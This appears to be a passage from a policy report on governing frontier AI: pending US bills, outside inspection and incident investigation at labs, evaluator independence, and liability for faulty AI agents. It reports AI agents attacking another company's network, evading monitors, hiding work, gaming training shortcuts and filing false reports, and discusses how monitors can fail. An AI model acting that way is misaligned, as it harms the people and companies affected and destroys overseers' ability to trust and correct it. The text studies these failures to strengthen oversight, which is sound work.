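The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, comes closest to the rule for medicines, because a company could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. Independent organisations would do the testing. In October Schiff had said that profits and global competition made voluntary safeguards insufficient, citing "too much of a collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed in 2025 that the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before they go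 on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never for sale. The bill would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They call the bill the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, and developers may have replaced their models more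 than once by then.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act leaves more to developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), licensed verifiers would assess whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of both.

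This test is reasonable in principle but hard to apply to an opaque model. Suppose a model would bring expected benefits of $15 billion and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the probability of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 2% the expected loss is $20 billion and it fails. No existing method can reliably distinguish a 1% risk of an unprecedented event from a 2% risk, so the verdict could depend on which verifier the developer hired. The bill gives verifiers some reason to be careful, because one that approves an inadequately protected model can lose its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

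The July text gives the government a more flexible emergency power than the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests. It defines the phrase as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage from certain causes. Under a literal reading, the Secretary would have to show that the risk exists now, but not that the disaster is near. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning. A company that broke an emergency order could face criminal charges and a civil penalty of up to $10 million, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

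Trahan has since revised the bill. Her new version would add audits of how companies use AI to build later AI systems, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It would also let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original bill with her, has not formally joined the new version.

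Anthropic's draft places the heaviest burden on the government. Politico revealed the draft on October 16, and CNA summarised that report in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Only the Commerce Department could seek an order to suspend a model, and only from a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The draft would forbid every other federal agency from suspending a model. Outside evaluators who found an imminent risk of this kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours, so the government would not depend entirely on its own investigations.

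On the public evidence, the Commerce Department would probably have lost if this draft had applied in June. It would have had to persuade a judge that a way around Fable 5's safeguards would soon contribute to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, while Anthropic argued that other models could do the same tasks. Under the MONITOR Act, Anthropic would instead have needed approval before releasing Fable 5, and the regulator could have asked it to show that the safeguards held. Anthropic clearly benefits from the draft's rule, but its experience in June is also a fair reason to want a judge involved. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

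Senate negotiations have produced less that outsiders can assess. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. In October, The News International reported in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* that John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. Hashim and colleagues did not include that bill in their December comparison.

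Democrats will control both chambers from January. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so any of these bills would need either Trump's signature or considerable Republican support.

### Delay, favouritism and political abuse

Developers would have to wait for approval, and the wait could be much longer than the review. Suppose models arrive at random times, reviews vary randomly in length, and a regulator handles one at a time. If it can complete m reviews a year and receives n applications, the average time from application to decision, in years, is

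1 / (m − n)

A regulator that can complete 12 reviews a year and receives 10 applications takes six months on average to decide, although each review takes one month. With 11 applications, the average rises to a year. If the regulator can complete 15 reviews and receives 10 applications, the average is about 2.4 months. A licensing law would therefore need to pay for more reviewers than the average workload seems to require.

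Congress could also set a deadline for the review, but it would have to decide what happens when the regulator misses it. If the model may then go on sale, an overworked agency in effect approves models it has not assessed, and the burden of proof returns to the government. If the model must stay off the market, the agency can block it by doing nothing. A compromise would allow a limited release, with fewer customers and stricter monitoring, until the review is complete.

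Approval could also favour established companies, which have staff to write safety cases and know the officials who read them. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics said in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* that even Trump's voluntary process might become gatekeeping that helped incumbents. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act's July text would require a verifier's assessment only from developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. This would exempt most newcomers but, like SB 53's revenue test, it would also exempt a well-funded company that had sold little. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, even if powerful models become cheaper to build.

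Political abuse is a more serious objection, and the events of June make it hard to dismiss. The James Madison Institute argues that an administration can extract concessions from a company that needs White House permission to earn revenue, first on safety and then on what a model may say. Conner imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats. Anthropic's case already gave cause for suspicion, because in March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries.

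Conner proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions but require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. Courts could review restrictions without requiring a burden of proof as heavy as the one in Anthropic's draft. For example, Congress could let the Commerce Department suspend a model for two weeks on reasonable grounds, but require the department to convince a judge before extending the suspension. That would allow time to investigate an opaque model in an emergency and limit the damage if the order was mistaken or vindictive.

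Published standards would help too, because a company could compare its treatment with that of its competitors. Regulators would still have some discretion, because "unacceptably dangerous" leaves a lot to judgement. A regulator that wanted to punish a company could find its safety case less convincing than a rival's.

### Safety cases that persuade without proving

The people who write a safety case usually want the product approved, so they may collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an official review of the crash, found that the case had missed serious dangers and left many hazards unresolved. He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because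 it had flown successfully for 30 years.

METR's review of the safety case for Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar but far less serious weakness. METR drew confidence from a clean public record when nobody had yet discovered an early version's break-in. Its conclusion about catastrophic risk may still have been correct, but the clean record was weaker evidence than it seemed.

An opaque model makes this kind of mistake easier, because reviewers cannot check a plausible argument against a full account of how the model works. A regulator could still ask a separate team to make the strongest case that the model is dangerous, and pay that team for any serious flaws it finds. It could also require the developer to state before testing which results would stop the release, so that the company cannot explain away a bad result later.

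## Outside inspection and incident investigation

A team arguing against a developer's safety case can use only the evidence it sees, and the developer holds nearly all of that evidence. Outside inspectors have the same problem, and nobody can give them a full explanation of the model. They can still check many of the developer's safety claims, because many concern its records or experiments. If the developer says that its monitors read every agent's reasoning, an inspector can compare the monitors' logs with a random sample of agent runs. If it says that new training fixed a fault, the inspector can repeat the test that revealed the fault. An inspector can make both checks without understanding how the model works, but needs the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

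### What each level of access can establish

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database and then reports that the files were already damaged. The conclusions an inspector can draw depend on which evidence she can access.

| Access to | What the inspector can do | What she could learn about the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Give the model similar tasks and count the failures | Roughly how often it deletes files and misreports it |
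| Written reasoning | Read the chain of thought beside the agent's actions | Whether the agent wrote that its report was false |
| Weights and internals | Rerun the model from any point, and record or alter its activations | Whether the activations represented the report as false, and what would have made the agent stop |
| Training data | Search past training for similar conduct, or retrain without some of the data | Whether training rewarded false reports |
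| Staff and records | Interview employees and read alerts, messages and incident reports | Whether the company had seen the fault before, and what it did |

An inspector who has the model's weights but no access to staff could study the agent's decision for months without learning that an engineer had already reported the same fault.

Outside testers have often had access to little more than a model's outputs. METR has tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Testing before release can reveal problems before customers encounter them, but METR said its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit. In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's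 auditing role*, it said it had worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

The ability to rerun a model is especially valuable when the model is opaque. Anthropic abandoned its first explanation of the Mythos 5 break-in after restarting the model with altered evidence. An outsider with the same transcripts and model could have run the same test.

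### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how the terms of access shape the findings. OpenAI set the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13. This excluded the message boards that agents had used since May, and the attack on OpenAI's own network that continued after July 13. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. One question, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour, was included at OpenAI's request.

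The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Their scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. The public therefore learned very little about how well the company had handled the attack, although it learned a great deal about what the agents wrote that week.

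OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The private report to the company contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. According to a statement at the top of the public report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

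The outside investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was an understandable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant nobody could restart the agents at the point where they chose to attack.

OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, then invited them back twice. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample overrepresents attackers, so it can't be used to estimate what share of the agents on the message board took part in the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

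The investigators then checked whether this set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they judged that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. The check is powerful because a company can't know in advance which messages an inspector will draw. If OpenAI had withheld the transcripts for 10% of the messages, the chance of finding a transcript for all 100 would have been 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board, so the method would not detect a company that had removed the same agents from both the board and the transcripts.

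The extra visits also corrected a mistake. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually the one that coordinated much of the work. If they had stopped after two days on site, their report would probably have misdescribed how the agents organised themselves.

The investigators had to use AI for most of the reading. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged three million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly a century of full-time work. OpenAI eventually let the investigators' models process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit, and provided about $400,000 worth of computing for free.

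It is harder to justify relying so heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. A model from another developer might have caught some of Sol's errors by reading the same transcripts. OpenAI would reasonably hesitate to send its secrets to a competitor, but it could avoid that problem by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

METR accepted no payment apart from computing resources. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected its judgement during drafting and redaction.

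### A survey that companies could leave

METR had more control over the publication of its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

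Any company participating in METR's report could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its information. Suppose five companies join a similar survey and the evaluator finds 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 serious incidents, an average of 6. If the company with 18 incidents withdraws, the published average falls to 3, and readers have no reason to suspect anything is missing. All four companies named in METR's report stayed to the end, but outsiders can't tell whether a fifth joined and then withdrew.

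METR said the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". The exit option may have been necessary to persuade companies to join, but it would make little sense in a legal duty because the companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to use it.

### Air accidents and root causes

Critics of OpenAI's terms have compared them with those under which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American air crashes, works. The NTSB sets the scope of its own investigations, can issue subpoenas and writes its own reports. It relies on manufacturers for expertise, and Boeing's engineers routinely help investigate crashes of Boeing aircraft. There is therefore a respected precedent for an AI investigator relying on the developer's staff. But Boeing can't limit the NTSB to one week of an aircraft's history or remove passages from its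 report.

AI incidents are easier to investigate than air crashes in one respect, because investigators can rerun a model thousands of times if the developer preserves it and lets them, but can't fly a wrecked aircraft again. However, AI incidents can be much harder to notice than an airliner crash. Anthropic took seven months to discover one of Claude's break-ins. An AI equivalent of the NTSB would therefore have little to investigate without a duty to report incidents. It would also have to work faster, because air-crash investigations often take a year or more and developers replace their models sooner than that.

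The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a proposal that METR published on July 28, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. Companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. Investigators would establish what the agents did, how their reasoning developed and whether they deceived anyone. They would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause.

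This requires much more access than OpenAI gave. Investigators would run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they could also do ablation tests, which means training a model without part of the data and seeing how it behaves. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, for example, an agent received a reward for copying a program it was supposed to recreate. If a model trained without such episodes no longer looked for forbidden shortcuts, the episodes were probably part of the cause. If it still did, they might be harmless, or other data might have produced the same behavior. Repeating the whole training run would cost about as much as the original, so investigators would more plausibly repeat only a late stage.

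METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts from a narrower one first. The six days at OpenAI fit the description of a narrower investigation fairly well, but the proposal only works if a search for causes in training follows.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By autumn the two companies were inviting evaluators in before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six people received company equipment, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic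 cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will be able to publish without approval, though Anthropic can still redact what they publish.

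Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company concedes the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't remove her. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also objects to the team's size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, predicting that the team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right if the aim is to cover the whole company, but six people who can pick their own samples can still check particular claims quite rigorously.

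OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, after Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Apollo Research will place six people in the company for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' internal computations, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run and sample the training records, which the Hugging Face investigators could not do.

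*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor during training, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal but not what the engineer said. The rule guards against publishing an employee's mistake, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over evidence that may exist only in people's memories.

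OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", and objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Thezvi writes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

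Employees may be reluctant to talk, and inspectors who rely on interviews will learn less from people who fear for their jobs. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his characterisation.

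### The White House Accord and the EU AI Office

Both companies' programmes also count towards the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages each signatory to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Trump presented the accord on September 29. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it.

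The accord is voluntary. When CNBC examined it in October, nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or who they would report to. A company could apparently comply by hiring a firm that needs permission to publish. The accord may still make it embarrassing for a company to have no auditor.

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to help and require access to the model through a software interface or to its source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

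These powers may not cover research models that a company never sold. The act does not expressly let officials search a developer's offices, as EU competition law does, and it does not require the AI Office to publish what it finds. The office also needs people who can do the work, and they are scarce. METR already gives it technical assistance.

| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Who can block or cut the findings | How it could end |
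|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR, in agreements with each company | No company could block the report, but each could redact facts about itself | A company could leave silently |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions | OpenAI could redact non-public information | OpenAI decided whether to invite the investigators back |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices, outside a few closed categories | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Anthropic could stop a voluntary programme |
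| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI and each assessor | OpenAI can redact confidential information; under Apollo's terms, it can also refuse to confirm what staff said | OpenAI could choose not to extend the pilots |
| White House Accord | Each company and its auditor | Whatever their contract says | A company could abandon the pledge |
| EU AI Office | The office, within the act | The developer has no veto, but officials must protect trade secrets | The developer could take the model off the EU market |

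### Whether the evaluators are independent

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks questioned METR's independence in September. He criticized METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Some of METR's staff used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and some of its large donors are connected with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

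Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, alleged that METR depends on money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the allegation without verifying it. Moskovitz said he gains nothing personally from the shares. The head of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that Bass named as part of the funding chain, said it had not received the shares.

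METR says it takes no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees. The $400,000 of computing it used at OpenAI is small compared with the roughly $71 million in new commitments over six months that it announced in August. Its published work also looks independent, since nearly half of the rogue incidents in its catalogue come from Anthropic's models. A donor's indirect interest in a company's share price is still worth disclosing, because readers can't see which criticisms an evaluator decided not to make.

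METR's dependence on companies for access is a bigger problem than its donors. A company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back, and METR has twice acknowledged that the need for good relationships influenced its judgement. Another nonprofit in METR's place would have the same problem.

Companies also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A two-year experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, provides good evidence for that view. Where factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true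 figures were higher. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

A similar fund for AI would not need to be large. A 0.1% levy on the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year would raise $50 million annually, about a third of METR's recent rate of fundraising. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder because so few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, but a public body could at least choose the evaluator.

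### Trade secrets and security

Developers reasonably worry that evaluators will carry proprietary information to rivals, since a group such as METR works with several competing companies. But an inspector may need the facts a company most wants to protect. Anthropic, for instance, keeps its models' architecture off limits, and architecture determines whether a model reasons in words. An evaluator who doesn't know the architecture can't be sure how much a chain of thought leaves out. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when they are important to an assessment.

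The terms of an outside inspection can be very strict. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents from July 21 to August 11. OpenAI accompanied them on site, and the devices it lent them never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Some secrecy was sensible, because a detailed list of gaps in the monitoring would help an attacker, or an agent that found it online. Setting a fixed date to publish the details after OpenAI had repaired the gaps would have met that concern without leaving the public dependent on a summary.

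An evaluator that holds a developer's sensitive information also becomes a target for attackers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts such information into six levels. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. METR's *Updates* records that attackers still stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A model's weights could be stolen from any organisation that receives them, so it is usually safer for inspectors to work on the developer's machines.

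Restricting what inspection teams can share may also hide problems that companies have in common. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the resident team sees. If agents at two companies began hiding their work in the same way, the people who found it might be unable to compare their findings. A public inspectorate bound by secrecy laws could examine both companies' records, as bank examiners do when they check whether several banks hold the same bad loans.

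## Liability when nobody can explain the failure

A court can also force a company to open its records, but usually only after somebody has suffered harm and sued. David Sacks thinks the threat of such lawsuits is enough. According to Constantin, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability, arguing that liability and market pressure already disciplined them. Martin Casado's claim that decades of existing law cover AI supports a similar position.

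### How liability could replace prior rules

A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and it usually knows more about its product than any official does. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. The precaution prevents $4 million of harm on average, so a company liable for the accident will take it. Officials don't have to understand the system, choose the precaution or approve the system before release.

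This only works if victims can win. If they recover a quarter of their losses on average, the precaution saves the company just $1 million and is no longer worth buying. In general, a company that cares only about money will take a precaution when

c < w × d × H

where c is the cost of the precaution, d is the reduction in the probability of an accident, H is the harm, and w is the share of the harm that the company expects to pay for. Opacity threatens the liability-first position by reducing w.

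### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose Katrin, a homeowner in Austria, buys an AI agent to manage her heating. A small company built it on a frontier developer's model. While she is away in January, the agent turns the heating off during a hard frost, and the pipes freeze and burst. Repairs cost €40,000. To recover the money, she would normally have to prove that she suffered damage, that somebody was at fault or the product was defective, and that the fault or defect caused the damage.

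A plaintiff can prove damage with a repair bill. Fault is harder to prove because she has to identify something a careful company would have done differently, and the harm generally has to be of a kind the company could have foreseen. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that an AI system's independence obscures both fault and foreseeability. Courts are used to tools that people control and to people who are legally responsible for their own actions, but an AI agent acts with some independence and cannot be sued.

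Opacity is a weaker excuse than it appears, however, because a company can foresee a kind of accident without foreseeing the exact sequence of events. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor, makes this point in a paper described in The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. He would trace responsibility through the human choices about a system's objective, training, deployment, instructions and monitoring after release. Katrin could argue that any company selling a heating agent should expect it to misjudge a frost occasionally. After the attack on Hugging Face, a frontier developer would also struggle to argue that nobody could foresee an agent breaking into another company.

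Opacity weakens a fault-based claim most when the claimant has to prove causation. Suppose the company admits that it skipped a winter safety test. Katrin still has to show that the test would have revealed the problem and that fixing it would have saved her pipes. If nobody knows why the agent turned the heating off, she may not be able to show this, and the company can win even though it admits it was careless.

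Under strict liability, a claimant would not have to prove carelessness. She would still need to show that the product was defective, and one bad outcome may not be enough to prove that.

### Katrin's claim under the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026, and imposes strict liability for defects. Software counts as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The preamble (*Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) confirms that AI developers are manufacturers even if customers use their systems over the internet. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a large enough software update can turn one into a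 new product.

Katrin bought her agent in 2027, so the new rules apply. She can claim because she is a private individual and the damage is to her home. She can sue the company that sold the agent, and also the developer of the underlying model if a defect in the model made the agent defective. Either may have to pay the full amount. If the developer is outside the EU, she can sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. Neither company can use its terms of service to exclude its liability.

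As evidence, she shows the court the app's record of the heating going off and the local weather report. Because these make her claim plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs, test results and earlier complaints. It can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them, and can require the companies to present technical evidence in an understandable form. If a company refuses to disclose what the court orders, the court presumes that the product was defective. These powers deal well with corporate secrecy, but they can't produce an explanation of the failure if the companies don't have one.

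The next step is to establish a defect, which means that the product lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that turns off the heating in a frost also seems to be malfunctioning obviously, unless the seller shows that the energy supplier had sent a message asking customers to use less power. In that case the agent may have taken a reasonable request too far, and the malfunction is no longer obvious.

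To prove a defect in the ordinary way, Katrin might have to explain how the model weighed that message against the weather. Under the directive, however, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect is likely, and the court must then presume it. She does not have to explain the AI system's characteristics, or even how they make her case harder to prove.

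Suppose the seller has since updated the agent, and an expert runs the new version through 200 simulated frosts. In three of them, it turns the heating off without any message from the supplier. This suggests that the original agent was defective but doesn't prove it, because the earlier version might have behaved differently. A judge who thinks the original was 65% likely to be defective would reject the claim if national law required 90% confidence. Under the directive, the judge could treat 65% as "likely" and presume the defect. These percentages are illustrations, and the directive gives none. Frozen pipes are a typical result of a heating failure, so the court would also presume that the defect caused the damage.

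The companies can contest each presumption. They can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. Opacity could support this defence, but a company can discover a fault without being able to explain it. If the original agent also failed in 1.5% of frosts, testing it in 200 simulated frosts would have had about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. The court would consider the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, including knowledge that emerged while the company could still update the product. A report from another customer in December could therefore defeat the defence in January.

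The defence is more plausible for a failure that occurs once in ten million runs. But the preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes, and courts will have to reconcile that statement with the defence. Member states can remove the defence, though new exceptions must be limited to particular categories of product.

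### What the directive leaves out

Katrin's case fits the directive unusually well. Companies cannot claim under it, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. It also excludes damage to data used for professional purposes, and does not by itself compensate people for purely financial losses, invasions of privacy or discrimination. If an agent lost a customer's savings in a bad investment, the directive would not cover the loss, although other laws might.

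The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill some of these gaps. It would have covered fault-based claims by individuals and companies for any damage that national law recognised, according to questions and answers published by EUbusiness. Under its "presumption of causality", a court could have presumed the causal link if a company had breached a relevant duty and the breach was reasonably likely to have affected the AI system's performance. Katrin would then have had a much better answer to a company that admitted skipping a compulsory test.

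In explaining its proposal, the Commission warned that without such help, victims could face very high initial costs and much longer proceedings, and might not sue at all. It added that companies would find it hard to predict and insure their liability if each national court adapted old rules in its own way. The Commission nevertheless announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

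Constantin is only half right to present Europe as having reached Sacks's conclusion about liability, because the EU also kept the AI Act's duties. Liability law and these duties support each other. If a claimant shows that a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, the court presumes the product was defective. Records that developers must keep by law can also help her.

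### The same accident in the United States

If Katrin lived in Minnesota, she would generally have to show only that her account was more likely true than not, a lower standard than in many European countries. But she might first have to argue about whether the agent was a product. The American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of the law, defines products mainly as tangible goods. Scherer warned in 2016 that courts could treat AI as either a product or a service. If a court treated the agent as a service, she would probably have to prove negligence.

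To prove a design defect, claimants in many states must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Katrin cannot propose a better set of weights, but she could point to a few lines of ordinary code that would have kept the house above 5°C whatever the model's output. She could make this argument without explaining the model. It is harder to make against a general-purpose agent, because no one can list every action that such code should forbid.

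American courts can also infer negligence from the accident itself. The rule goes back to an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a shop's upper window onto a man in the street. He could not show what anyone had done wrong, but the court held that barrels do not usually fall from windows without negligence. A claimant generally has to show that such accidents rarely happen when people take care, and that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. Many courts similarly allow an inference from the accident that a product was defective.

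This doctrine seems to suit opaque systems because it doesn't require anyone to explain how the failure happened. It does require some idea of how often careful companies have the same accident. Suppose half of all heating agents come from careful companies and half from careless ones. Over a million days of use, the careless companies' agents turn the heating off in a frost 10 times, and the careful companies' agents do so once. The chance that a given accident involved a careless company's agent is then 10/11, or 91%. If the careful companies' agents fail eight times instead, the chance is 10/18, or 56%. If both groups fail equally often, the accident is no evidence of carelessness.

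People have centuries of experience with barrels but very little comparable data on AI agents, though incident reports could provide it. The condition about control is also difficult, because Katrin's instructions, the seller's software and the developer's model may all have contributed to the failure.

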